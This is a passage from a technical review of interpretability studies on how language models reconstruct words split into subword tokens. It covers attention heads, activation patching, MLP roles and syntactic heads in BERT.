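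The attention plots are decent evidence that the head joins pieces, because they show it spreading its weight in the right places. The 99.09% adds little to that evidence. Correia and colleagues did not remove the head to see whether the translations got worse.

### Subword-merging heads in Llama 2

The last head in the table is the kind we would expect in a GPT-style model. In 2024, Ferrando and Voita looked for such heads in Llama 2-7B, using 1,000 sentences of web text. They used the contribution scores described earlier instead of attention weights. This matters because attention weights always sum to 1, so they make a head look equally active at every token, even when its contribution is close to zero. A head with nothing to join can put its weight on a sink whose transformed vector is short, and so add almost nothing to the residual stream.

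This let them define a subword-merging head by what it does at both kinds of token:

- In at least 70% of cases, later pieces of a word get more than half of the head's influence from earlier pieces of the same word.
- In at least 70% of cases, the head's total influence on the first piece of a word is no more than 0.005%.

They also excluded previous-token heads, which they defined as heads that put more than half of their influence on the previous token in at least 70% of cases.

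Both the exclusion and the second condition keep out previous-token heads, which meet the first condition perfectly for *preposterous* but also read *the* at *prep* with full strength. (Previous-token heads may still help to rebuild words, but their behaviour isn't evidence that the model treats the pieces as a group.)

Some heads passed. They are in the lowest layers of Llama 2 and are among the most important heads there, as measured by the share each contributes to the tokens' vectors. Ferrando and Voita also found a hint of these heads in a separate analysis. For each token, they listed how much every head and MLP in the model contributed, and plotted the lists so that similar ones appeared close together. First pieces and later pieces of words formed clearly different clusters, so the model processes the two kinds of token differently.

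This is the strongest observational evidence for such heads, because the definition tests heads at the tokens where a word-joining head and a previous-token head behave differently. The thresholds are still fairly loose, since a head can pass even if it reads mostly from outside the word at 30% of later pieces. A large contribution to a vector also does not prove that later layers use it.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* gives some reason for caution about naming heads after a single job. Its 2026 census of the 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, classed 1,005 as diffuse, meaning no single operation dominated. However, the census had no category for pieces of the same word. It would have counted a link from *erous* to *prep* as a link to a token two to eight places back, so a subword-merging head could easily look like a mixture. The census also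 found that a quarter of the heads put at least 90% of their weight on sinks at more than 22.6% of tokens. Heads that are inactive much of the time are therefore common, as Ferrando and Voita's second condition requires.

### Words of four pieces

Two-piece words are a poor test, because the earlier piece is always the previous token. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used four-piece words. They prepared two sets of 16-token texts, one in which the last four tokens formed a single word and one in which they did not. They measured how much attention the final token gave to each earlier token.

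In head 5 of layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, an open model from 2023, when the last four tokens formed a word, the final piece attended most to the first piece and less to the two in between. The pattern was absent from the other set. A previous-token head would do the reverse, and a general preference for nearby tokens can't explain the pattern either, since the first piece is the furthest away of the three.

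A simpler rule could produce much of this pattern, however. The first piece of a word typically begins with a space, and the later pieces don't. A head that attended to the most recent token with a space in front would find the first piece of a split word without having learned which pieces go together. It would still join the pieces of words, but by using the space as a boundary mark. A test could separate the two explanations by using pieces that never form a word, such as the first piece of one word followed by later pieces of another. If the head still attended to the first piece, the space would be enough to explain its attention.

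Lad and colleagues present this head as a case study, with a plot but no score for how often the pattern holds. They report finding heads in the early layers that serve only to build multi-token words, but the plot alone cannot show that these heads do nothing else. Showing that would require a check like Ferrando and Voita's second condition, run on ordinary text.

They do have broader evidence that early layers concentrate on nearby tokens. In the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models they tested in 2024, a larger share of attention went to the five preceding tokens in early layers than in later ones. A model that joins the pieces of words in its early layers would show this pattern, but so would one with many previous-token heads.

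### Reading the behaviour from the weights of GPT-2

All of these studies ran a model on chosen texts. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, instead calculated what the first layer of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would tend to attend to, using only its weights. This is possible in the first layer because each token's vector is still very simple. It is the sum of a vector $e$ for the token itself and a vector $p$ for its position, divided by a scaling factor $\sigma$. The attention score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is then

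$$s_{ij}=\frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}+\frac{b\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

where $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices and $b$ comes from a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms:

| Term | What it depends on | What Kamoda and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| $e_iWe_j^{\top}$ | Both tokens | High for some pairs that form a word or name |
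| $p_iWp_j^{\top}$ | Both positions | Rises and falls in waves, high for nearby tokens |
| $b\,p_j^{\top}$ | Position of the earlier token | Rises almost steadily through the text |
| $b\,e_j^{\top}$ | The earlier token | In head 7, higher for rare tokens |
| $p_iWe_j^{\top}$ and $e_iWp_j^{\top}$ | One token and the other's position | Small effect |

The third term favours nearby tokens because a GPT-style head can attend only to the current token and earlier ones, so the highest position available is always close by. Together, the two position terms make the head favour nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are. The first term favours particular tokens among them.

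Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and calculated the first term for all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. For *iens* in head 7, *sap* (with a space in front) had the highest value and *Al* the second highest, which give *sapiens* and *Aliens*. For *tarian* in head 4, *Liber* had the highest value. The researchers ran no text through the model to get these matches, so their choice of sentences cannot explain them. However, the matches come from a list of examples that worked.

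For a more systematic test, the team checked whether each head gives high values to the tokens that often come just before the current one in a large collection of web text. The score is roughly the chance that the head ranks a token that precedes the current one above a token picked at random from the vocabulary, so 0.5 means the head has no useful preference. Head 7 averaged 0.88, followed by heads 11, 6 and 0 at 0.81, 0.79 and 0.73. Head 4 scored only 0.69 despite its good examples. Head 1 scored 0.40 because it mostly prefers copies of the current token, and a word seldom follows itself.

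But this test counts all neighbouring tokens, whether or not they belong to the same word. Head 7 also gives high values to *Peter*, *Jesse* and *Michael* when the current token is *Jackson*. A head could score well by favouring common sequences of whole words, such as *of the*, without ever joining a split word. So the test shows that some heads have learned which tokens tend to occur together, which is a weaker result than Ferrando and Voita's. Frequent sequences do include the pieces of many words, though, and the position terms make the match more likely to be real, since the head favours *sap* most strongly when it comes just before *iens*.

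A whole word such as *plan* has no earlier pieces, so a head that joins word pieces should stop reading from neighbouring tokens there. Kamoda and colleagues leave it to future work to explain, from the weights, how and where the model implements this switch. An attention sink at the first token is an obvious candidate, because unusual scaling at that position in GPT-2 can sharply raise its attention score. In longer texts, however, the position terms for nearby tokens overtake that score, and at token 500 the first token gets little weight in the calculation. The switch may be somewhere else, or GPT-2's first layer may not have one.

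The result may also not hold for newer models, most of which build position into the queries and keys and often omit the constant $b$.

Four heads in one layer score above 0.7, which suggests that they share the work of joining word pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a clear case of sharing in previous-token attention, where a single component of one layer's query weights extends across several heads. Removing this component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. If models similarly spread word-joining over several heads, a search for individual subword-merging heads will find only the most obvious ones.

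### Removing a subword-merging head

The forum post *Tracing Typos in LLMs* describes a direct test in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from 2024. Misspellings are useful for this test because they often make the tokenizer split a word it would otherwise leave whole. For example, *comptuer* becomes *com* + *pt* + *uer*. In the attention patterns for such words, the author noticed a first-layer head that moved information between pieces of the same word.

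The author then set this head's output to zero and prompted the model to define *comptuer*. The intact model defined it as a computer, a machine that can do calculations. Without the head, the model defined it as a verb meaning "to be a part of something". Removing the head had no noticeable effect on text without misspellings. Both results are what we would expect if the head joins the pieces of split words.

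A second experiment removed each head in turn. The author gave the model words with their first two letters swapped and asked for the correct spelling, using only words that the intact model got right. The author then measured how strongly the model preferred the first token of the correct word to the first token of the misspelling. Only removing the subword-merging head had a large effect. In an earlier version with full sentences, the same head mattered most, but several others mattered too, perhaps partly because a full sentence gives the model other clues to the intended word.

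This is the most direct evidence that a single head of this kind does something the model needs, but the study covers only one small model and, in the main test, one type of misspelling. The post doesn't say how many words were tested or give a figure for the effect on clean text. The test used zero ablation and was not repeated with mean ablation, which is less likely to disrupt later layers. Some evidence from a larger model supports the general idea. Busigin and Pinter found that first-layer attention in Llama 2-7B had about eight times more effect on split words than on ordinary pairs of words, although they tested the whole layer and not individual heads.

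A much bigger study of misspellings seems at first to disagree. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, tested ten Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models had to name a word, such as *cygnet* for *a young swan*, from a definition with a wrong character inserted into an important word. The heads that responded most distinctively to misspellings spread their attention widely instead of focusing on particular tokens. Removing them from Gemma 2 9B lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 0.93 to 0.81, but removing the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered it further, to 0.76.

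However, their method looks for heads that respond to wrong letters, and it would probably miss subword-merging heads. To separate the effect of a wrong letter from the effect of extra tokens, Tsuji and colleagues compared each misspelled text with a correctly spelled one that they had cut into the same number of tokens. If the misspelling *youneg* became *you* + *neg*, the comparison text might have *y* + *oung*. They looked for heads whose attention was unusually focused or spread out for the misspelling compared with both this text and the original. A subword-merging head should respond to *y* + *oung* much as it does to *you* + *neg*, since both are split words, so its score would be close to zero and the method would not select it.

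The random heads were also an unreliable baseline. Removing 22 of them from Gemma 2 27B cut accuracy on correctly spelled definitions from 1.00 to 0.35, so the sample may have included heads that almost every task depends on. Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and a different random sample could have given a very different comparison.

None of these results establishes what a subword-merging head passes from one piece to the next. To investigate this, *Tracing Typos in LLMs* converted the head's output directly into token predictions, skipping all the later layers. The earlier piece was rarely the top prediction, as it should have been if the head simply copied that piece. For *weather* misspelled as *ew* + *ather*, the ten most likely tokens at *ather* included *weld*, *wrap*, *ward* and *wallet*, and eight of the ten began with *w*, the last letter of *ew*. The paper reports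 a similar match with the previous piece's last letter in most of the words examined. Skipping the later layers is a crude way to read a first-layer output, because those layers may use the information in a form that does not correspond to any token. Even so, the head evidently carried some information about the earlier piece's spelling, which the model still had to turn into a word.

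## How much of a word's reconstruction do heads perform?

Heads carry information about a word's earlier pieces to its last piece, where MLPs turn it into something close to the model's representation of the whole word. In Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023, three heads in one layer carry much of this information. No experiment gives a single percentage for the heads' share of the work, because the model fails to rebuild the word if either step goes wrong.

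Lad and colleagues proposed in 2024 that detokenization is the first of four stages in a model's processing. In the other three, the model refines its features, assembles a prediction and sharpens it. If that is right, the vector of a word's last piece should represent the whole word in early layers.

### When the whole word becomes readable

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2-7B reconstructs words from their pieces. They ran the model on text containing words that its tokenizer always splits, and recorded the vector at each word's last piece after every layer. They then put each vector, on its own, into a new prompt in place of a word that the model had to repeat. If the model wrote out the original word, the vector must have contained enough information to identify all of the word's pieces.

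Most words became readable in this way after three to five layers, though some took up to 15. The best layers gave the right word 64% of the time. About 23% of words were not readable at any layer.

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the model recognises complete words or only common sequences of tokens. They made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words, keeping typical endings at the end. Given only the last piece's vector, a simple classifier could tell words from nonwords 89% of the time in the middle layers. With the second-to-last piece's vector instead, its accuracy fell to 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The second-to-last piece also forms common sequences with the pieces before it, so recognising common sequences can't explain most of the difference.

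To find the components responsible, the team then measured how much attention the last piece gave to the first in 5,571 two-piece words. As a control for previous-token attention, they measured how much attention whole words gave to the token before them. In layers 1 and 2, counting from zero, the last piece gave significantly more attention to the previous token than a whole word did, but from layer 3 to layer 17 it gave less. The model evidently gathers the pieces early and then mostly stops attending to them. These are averages for whole layers, so they don't show whether a few heads or many are responsible.

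Kaplan and colleagues tested the role of the MLPs with an ablation. They took words that are normally one token, such as *eating*, and split them into a stem and an ending. For each word, they then set to zero the MLP outputs that pointed towards the intact word's vector, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words readable at the last piece fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had almost no effect.

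This result is partly circular, since removing the vectors that point to a word is bound to make the total point to it less. A second test avoids this problem by measuring how well the model answers questions. When the researchers split the names of countries and asked for their capitals, the model was right 88% of the time. Removing random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%, while removing the ones that pointed to the country's name lowered it to 41%, so the model uses what these MLPs write.

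### Good and bad splits of the same word

Busigin and Pinter wanted to separate the contributions of attention and the MLPs, which requires a precise score for how well the model has rebuilt a word. They used English words that are one token in the model's vocabulary, 8,933 of them for Llama 2-7B, and split each into two smaller tokens. The model could then process the same word both ways. Their score, canonicity, compares the two results near the end of the network, at layer 30 of 32:

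$$\text{canonicity}=\frac{h_{\text{split}}\cdot h_{\text{whole}}}{\lVert h_{\text{split}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{whole}}\rVert}$$

Here $h_{\text{whole}}$ is the vector of the intact word and $h_{\text{split}}$ is the vector at the last piece of the split word. The score is 1 if they point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths.

Canonicity varies a lot between splits of the same word:

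| Split | Canonicity | Model's top guess for the next token |
|---|---|---|
| sh + own | 0.96 | in |
| show + n | 0.29 | ights |
| c + ried | 0.92 | out |
| cr + ied | 0.29 | ie |
| med + ian | 0.92 | et |
| media + n | 0.26 | ation |

When *shown* is split into *show* + *n*, the model predicts *ights* next, as if the *n* were the start of *nights*. When *advanced* is split into *advance* + *d*, it predicts *raft* or *iet*. Both splits follow the words' grammar, yet *ad* + *vanced*, which doesn't, works almost as well as the intact word. These examples are extreme, because Busigin and Pinter picked words with very large gaps between their best and worst splits. Still, they help explain why tokenizers that respect morphemes don't reliably produce better models. A grammatical split can leave a last piece that the model treats as the start of another word.

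The canonicity score also correlates with the model's output. Among the fifth of splits with the highest scores, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

### Copying one layer's attention

Busigin and Pinter then formed pairs from one good split and one bad one, with one piece in common:

- **Same last piece:** *po* + *or* (canonicity 0.91) and *err* + *or* (0.48). The last piece starts with the same vector in both runs, so any difference there must arrive through attention.
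- **Same first piece:** *fo* + *lder* (0.94) and *fo* + *od* (0.51). The heads have the same first piece to read from, so the difference must come mainly from how the model processes the last piece.

There were more than 6,000 pairs of each kind. The researchers used activation patching to copy one component's output at the last piece from the good run into the bad run, then checked whether the bad run had moved towards the good run's word. For instance, did *err* + *or* now look like *poor*? The result is a share of the possible improvement:

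$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{c_{\text{patched}}-c_{\text{bad}}}{c_{\text{good}}-c_{\text{bad}}}=\frac{0.69-0.44}{0.91-0.44}=53\%$$

Each $c$ is the similarity to the good run's intact word. The numbers are averages from copying Layer 1's attention output between pairs with the same last piece. Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so Layer 1 is the model's second layer. No other single component at any layer had as large an effect in these pairs, and copying the attention output of an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap.

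The patch also changed the model's predictions. The bad run's next-token prediction matched the one for the good run's intact word 3.5% of the time before the patch and 27.6% of the time after it. The good split's prediction matched 60.4% of the time.

Early attention also carries information between ordinary words, so the effect might have little to do with joining the pieces of a word. Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment with pairs of words such as *the cat* and *a cat*. These pairs have no single-token form, so the researchers scored both the pairs and the split words by their similarity to the good run's final vector. Copying Layer 1's attention output closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary words and 50.8% for split words. This is good evidence that the layer does something special for split words. A fuller test would also have used common phrases, whose words are as predictable from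 each other as the pieces of a word.

In pairs with the same last piece, a single layer's attention can transfer 53% of the difference. Later layers in the patched run can still read *err* at the first position, which pulls the result back towards *error*. The 53% is not the share of reconstruction that heads perform. Attention as a whole must account for the entire difference, because nothing else can bring in information about the first piece.

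The other set of pairs gives almost the opposite result:

| Output copied at the last piece | Same last piece | Same first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention | 53% | 1% |
| Most effective MLP | 28% (Layer 2) | 53% (Layer 1) |

When the first piece is the same, attention passes on almost the same information, and the MLP determines whether the model rebuilds the word. The two 53% figures come from different pairs and can't meaningfully be added.

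### The three heads

Most of the attention effect comes from heads 24, 27 and 28. Copying the output of head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and copying heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Copying all three closed 39%, well above the 24% sum of those two results, so testing heads one at a time would have underestimated their effect. The layer's other 29 heads supply the rest of the 53%, and none of them contributes much.

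Almost all of this effect comes through the values at the first piece. Swapping the queries, keys or attention weights between the two runs changed very little. So the heads attend to *err* much as they attend to *po*, but copy different information from each. The attention weights alone show that these heads connect the pieces, but not which words the model will rebuild.

Busigin and Pinter's results don show whether these are subword-merging heads in the strict sense that Ferrando and Voita used for the same model, with almost no influence on tokens that begin a word, because they compared split words with ordinary words only for the whole layer, not for each head. Their measurements of head 27 suggest that it could be a previous-token head, which copies whatever came before. Between two words with the same first piece, the head's outputs at the last piece had a cosine similarity of 0.998,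 so the direction of its output hardly depends on what the last piece is. But cosine similarity ignores length, so head 27 could still write much more strongly for split words than for whole ones.

The outputs of the three heads also only weakly resembled the intact word's input vector. Their average cosine similarity with it was 0.053, or an angle of about 87 degrees, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{4096}$, or ±0.016, so the average is small but clearly above zero. Reconstruction still tended to be better when a split's signal pointed more towards the intact word, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

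### Does the MLP look the word up or build it?

Setting the Layer 1 MLP's output at the last piece to zero lowered average canonicity for good splits from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the Layer 0 MLP had a similar effect, and removing any one MLP after Layer 3 had almost none. Kaplan and colleagues thus agree with Busigin and Pinter that MLPs complete the reconstruction that attention starts, but they disagree about how MLPs do this.

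Kaplan and colleagues describe retrieval, in which the gathered pieces act as a key and the MLP's weights return a word from an internal lexicon larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. Busigin and Pinter describe continuous composition, in which the MLP combines the heads' signal with the last piece's own vector. Their main evidence is another experiment with the Layer 1 MLP, in which they multiplied its output by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha=0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha=1$ and then declined. Because they found no sudden step, they concluded that the MLP does not look words up one by one.

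This doesn't follow, because they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it. If $m$ is that output and $r$ is the rest of the residual stream, the next layer receives $r+\alpha m$. That sum changes smoothly with $\alpha$ whether the MLP built $m$ from parts or retrieved it whole. A better test would be to gradually strengthen the heads' signal going into the MLP and check whether the output moves steadily or jumps from one word to another.

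Kaplan and colleagues describe a soft lexicon, in which several vectors combine to form a word and more than one layer may store it. Their classifier's mistakes fit both accounts. It rejected rare real words such as *Unitarianism*, as expected if the model had never stored them, but accepted plausible invented words such as *nonwith*, which the model almost certainly never stored.

Other studies are divided too. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) tested six models and found that in most of them the vectors of rebuilt words have the same geometry as simple sums of their pieces' vectors. That favours composition. But Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, show that the pieces' input vectors don't contain enough by themselves. They gave eight models new single tokens for frequent words in medical benchmarks, many of which the original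 tokenizers split:

| Vector for each new token | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 57.5 |
| Average of the pieces' input vectors | 60.8 |
| Vector trained to reproduce the model's processing of the split word | 64.6 |
| No new tokens (original splits) | 66.5 |

Averaging the pieces recovered about a third of the gap between random vectors and the original splits, while the trained vectors recovered about four-fifths. Much of a split word's meaning therefore comes from what the layers add to the pieces. *Palatable*, for example, is hard to guess from *pal*, *at* and *able*. The MLP may well combine its inputs continuously while its weights store information about particular words, in which case both accounts are partly right.

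### Longer words and relays

In a word of three or more pieces, information about the first piece can reach the last one directly or through the pieces in between. To test which route it takes, Busigin and Pinter split words into up to six pieces and compared pairs that differ only in the first piece, such as *ant* + *ic* + *ipa* + *tion* and *part* + *ic* + *ipa* + *tion*. They copied the whole residual stream at the last piece, layer by layer, until the patch closed 80% of the gap. Two-piece words reached that point at Layer 2, three-piece words at Layer 5 and six-piece words at Layer 6, so most of the extra depth comes with the third piece.

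They then ran the patch in reverse, inserting vectors from a bad split at the middle pieces of the matching good split. The middle tokens are identical in both, so any damage at the end must come from information those positions had already received from the first piece. Patching all the middle positions lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. Each position mattered for only two or three layers, starting about one layer after the position before it, as if information were passed from one position to the next.

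When the researchers corrupted one position at a time in five-piece words, the separate losses added up to much less than the loss from corrupting the positions together. The relays can evidently compensate for one another in part. Most of the canonicity remained even after the joint corruption, which suggests that the last piece also gets information by a more direct route. The head that Lad and colleagues found in Pythia, which attends from the fourth piece of a word straight to the first, would provide such a route.

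Relays make it harder to identify the heads involved. A relay from *prep* to *ost* and then from *ost* to *erous* needs only links between neighbouring tokens, which an ordinary previous-token head could supply. The model can therefore join all the pieces of *preposterous* without any head that attends to the whole word.

### Twelve models

Busigin and Pinter repeated the main experiments on twelve open models released between 2019 and 2024. In all of them, attention delivered information about the first piece and the MLPs then used it. What varied was the number of layers this took, and the variation followed the way each model represents position:

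| How the model represents position | Models | Gap closed by the end of Layer 1 | 80% closed, two pieces | 80% closed, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J, Llama 2, Gemma 2, three Pythia models | 52–83% | Layers 1–3 | Layers 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | 51% | Layer 5 | Layer 17 |
| Learned vectors | GPT-Neo, two GPT-2 models, two OPT models | 2–26% | Layers 5–10 | Layers 11–17 |

Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the attention score between two tokens reflects the distance between them. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the score that grows with distance. The older method adds a learned vector for each absolute position, such as "token 37", and the model has to learn that token 36 comes just before it. Busigin and Pinter suggest that this is why models using the older method need more layers, but they haven't tested the explanation.

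The pattern could reflect some other difference between model families, since only twelve models were tested and most current models use rotary encoding. But training data, tokenizer and size don't explain it. GPT-J and GPT-Neo used the same training data and tokenizer, yet Layer 1 closed 83% of the gap in GPT-J and 4% in GPT-Neo. GPT-J is much larger than GPT-Neo, but so is the bigger OPT model, where Layer 1 closed 16%.

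Kamoda and colleagues found that heads in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 favour tokens that often come just before the current one. In the two larger versions that Busigin and Pinter tested, the first two layers closed only 2% of the gap. If the smallest version works similarly, its first-layer heads may start gathering the pieces of a word, but the word isn't reconstructed until much later.

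In every model, the outcome is largely determined by the time this process ends. Busigin and Pinter subtracted the average vector of bad splits from the average vector of good ones to get a single direction, then scored new splits by how far their vectors pointed that way. At Layer 2 of Llama 2-7B, a randomly chosen good split scored higher than a randomly chosen bad one 94% of the time for words on their own and 97% for words in Wikipedia sentences. They left out the middle 60% of splits, which made the task easier.

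### Reading one character at a time

A harsher test is to split every word into single characters. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that models can understand text with unusual splits like this, although they almost never generate it. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models understand such text by rebuilding the usual tokens.

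They gave three models from 2024 multiple-choice questions spelled out in characters. At every layer, they compared each character's vector with the input vectors of the whole vocabulary and kept the five best matches. If $T$ is the set of tokens that the text would normally have and $P_\ell$ is the set of all matches at layer $\ell$, the word recovery score is

$$R_\ell=\frac{|T\cap P_\ell|}{|T|}$$

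The table gives each model's highest score across layers, with the range over four sets of questions:

| Model | Word recovery score | Accuracy lost when reading characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.7–96.8% | 3.5–7.8 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.1–55.4% | 2.3–9.1 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.9–71.2% | 30.8–35.8 points |

The score is generous because a match anywhere in the text counts. *What is natural gas?* has 20 characters, which allows up to 100 guesses at five tokens, and one of the five is a question mark that needs no rebuilding. Yang and colleagues also ran a stricter version that counts a match only at the word's own characters. Its scores were slightly lower but followed the same pattern across layers and models.

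The more serious problem is that the score doesn't explain why some models lose less accuracy than others. Llama recovered more words than Qwen on every set of questions but lost far more accuracy. This may be partly because Llama recovers only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recovered more words early and lost less accuracy, but Yang and colleagues could not explain the differences between families.

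Two interventions suggest that the models rely on the recovered words. In the first, Yang and colleagues removed the part of each character's vector that pointed towards the word it belonged to. Accuracy fell sharply when they started the removal in the early layers, but hardly changed when they started in the late ones.

The second concerns attention among the characters of one normal token, which Yang and colleagues call "in-group attention". They blocked it with a mask like the one that hides later tokens in GPT-style models. Blocking it from an early layer onwards lowered accuracy substantially, while starting later had much less effect. Blocking it in only the first five layers still lowered the recovery score in all three models.

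In one example, *What is the capital of France?* was spelled out and only the links among the letters of *France* were blocked. The probability of *Paris* fell from 0.9998 to 0.18. The next most likely answers were *Rome* at 0.17 and *Berlin* at 0.12, so the model still had the information that the question was about a capital but had lost most of the information about which country.

The mask covers every head in a layer, so the experiment shows that attention within words matters but not which heads are responsible. Yang and colleagues say that they have not identified them. The experiment also doesn't test the effect of blocking the same number of links between neighbouring characters of *different* words, which would have been an easy control to add. Early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, so blocking those links might also do damage. The *France* example suggests that the harm is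 specific to the masked word, but it is only one sentence.

Experiments with scrambled words support the same conclusion. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 models misspellings such as *relatinioshp* and compared the last piece with the intact word, using a score much like canonicity. Mild scrambling left the final score close to 1, and heavy scrambling lowered it to about 0.5. Hiding the rest of the sentence made little difference, so the models must have rebuilt the words mainly from their pieces. Wei and colleagues also describe heads that attend strongly to the pieces of scrambled words, but their evidence is the amount of attention, not the effect of removing the heads.

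### Words with no token of their own

Measuring canonicity requires an intact version of the word for comparison, so Busigin and Pinter could study only words that their tokenizers keep whole. Canonicity is undefined for a word such as *preposterous* if the tokenizer always splits it. Yet the words that models most often have to rebuild are technical terms, rare words and names.

The artificial splits may also be harder than natural ones. *Poor* will seldom have appeared as *po* + *or* in the training data, whereas a naturally split word appears in the same pieces almost every time. But naturally split words tend to be rarer, so the model has had less chance to learn them. Canonicity may also be too strict, since it would count a split word as a failure if the model represented it well but in a different direction from the intact word. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge this possibility and say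 that their mechanism may not extend to naturally split words.

Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test doesn't need an intact version of a word, so it can be used on naturally split words. About 77% of these passed in at least one layer. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to newer models, mainly Qwen3-30B-A3B, in fourteen languages. Some of these languages depend heavily on detokenization. Odia needs about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content.

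Mehta and colleagues looked for partly built words as well as complete ones. In *L* + *ay* + *la*, they could read *Lay* at the second piece after the first layer, and *Layla* at the last piece after the fifth. They found this gradual merging from the front of the word in several languages. It resembles the relays in Busigin and Pinter's longer words and suggests that naturally split words go through a similar process. But neither repetition study patched individual heads, so we don't know whether heads 24, 27 and 28 of Llama 2-7B have the same function for *preposterous* as for *po* + *or*.

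## Do heads group words into phrases?

Some heads in BERT each link words in one grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, with high accuracy. But researchers have not found a head that marks out phrases in general. Trees built from a single head's attention usually score no better than the right-branching rule, which ignores the words. A few frequent, mostly short-range relations could account for most of what looks like phrase structure in individual heads.

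Linguists describe the structure of a sentence either by the dependencies between its words or by its constituents, the spans that act as one unit, such as noun phrases. A word and everything that depends on it, directly or through other words, usually form a constituent. In the example sentence, *the*, *preposterous* and *of* depend on *plan*, and *1848* depends on *of*, so starting from *plan* gives *the preposterous plan of 1848*. A model that represented every dependency in a sentence would therefore represent most of its phrases too, but a head that follows only one relation captures only part of a phrase.

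### Heads that follow one relation

In 2019, Clark and colleagues scored the 144 heads of BERT-base on *Wall Street Journal* sentences that linguists had annotated with dependencies. The table shows the best head for each of eleven relations, and for all relations together, next to the best fixed offset:

| Relation | Example | Best head | Fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle and verb | *gave **up*** | 99.1% | 91.4% |
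| Determiner and noun | ***the** plan* | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | *mocked the **plan*** | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | ***was** mocked* | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive and noun | ***its** plan* | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition and its object | *of **1848*** | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Adjective and noun | ***preposterous** plan* | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Preposition and the word it modifies | *plan **of*** | 66.7% | 61.8% |
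| Subject and verb | ***press** mocked* | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Conjunction and clause | ***because** it failed* | 50.7% | 14.5% |
| Verb and clause after it | *said it **failed*** | 48.8% | 12.4% |
| All relations together | | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The result for direct objects is more impressive than the one for particles, even though accuracy is higher for particles. A particle nearly always follows its verb directly, so guessing the previous word is right 91.4% of the time. A direct object often has an article or an adjective in front of it, so no single distance works well, yet the best head finds the verb in 86.8% of cases. That head must be using something about the words themselves. It is also selective, since words other than nouns, which can't be direct objects, mostly attend to the end-of-passage marker.

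Head 10 in layer 4 has the top score for four relations: adjectives, nouns that modify other nouns, ordinary auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries. In all four, the dependent word normally comes shortly before the word it belongs to. The head may be following a broader pattern, such as attending from a word to the upcoming word it modifies, which the annotators divide into four labels. Its advantage over a fixed offset ranges from 0.2 points for noun modifiers to 42 for passive auxiliaries.

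Heads can also mark a relation differently from the annotators. In *the government's plan*, the annotation links *government* to *plan*, but the best head for possessives links *'s* to *plan*. Clark and colleagues counted this as correct, which makes sense because BERT wasn't trained on the annotation and there was no reason to expect its heads to follow the same conventions.

Htut and colleagues found much the same in BERT-large in 2019, using a different annotation scheme and ignoring the direction of links. The best heads reached 96.3% for determiners, against 56.7% for always choosing the most common offset, and 86.4% for objects, against 40.5%. They did much worse on adverbs (62.6% against 57.6%) and on phrases modifying a verb, such as *in March* (32.1% against 24.0%).

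They found more surprising results for RoBERTa, a 2019 model with BERT's design but more training. Its best heads scored below BERT's on 14 of the 15 relations, with only 74.4% for determiners and 69.3% for objects. RoBERTa does better than BERT on many language tasks, so a model evidently doesn't need heads that match grammatical relations as closely as BERT's do. *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a 2023 study of how such heads form, calls the tendency to develop them "syntactic attention structure".

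### From single links to a whole sentence

No head covers grammar as a whole. The best single head in BERT-base found 34.5% of all grammatical links between words, only about 8 points more than always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues tested this more directly by building a complete dependency tree from each head of BERT-large. The best trees usually beat right-branching trees, which link each word to the next, but only slightly, even though their method was given the annotated main word of each sentence and the right-branching rule was not. Training the model further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, or whether one sentence follows from another, made little difference.

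The links could still add up across heads. To find out, Clark and colleagues trained a small parser that takes BERT's attention weights as input. In its simplest form, the probability that word $j$ depends on word $i$ is

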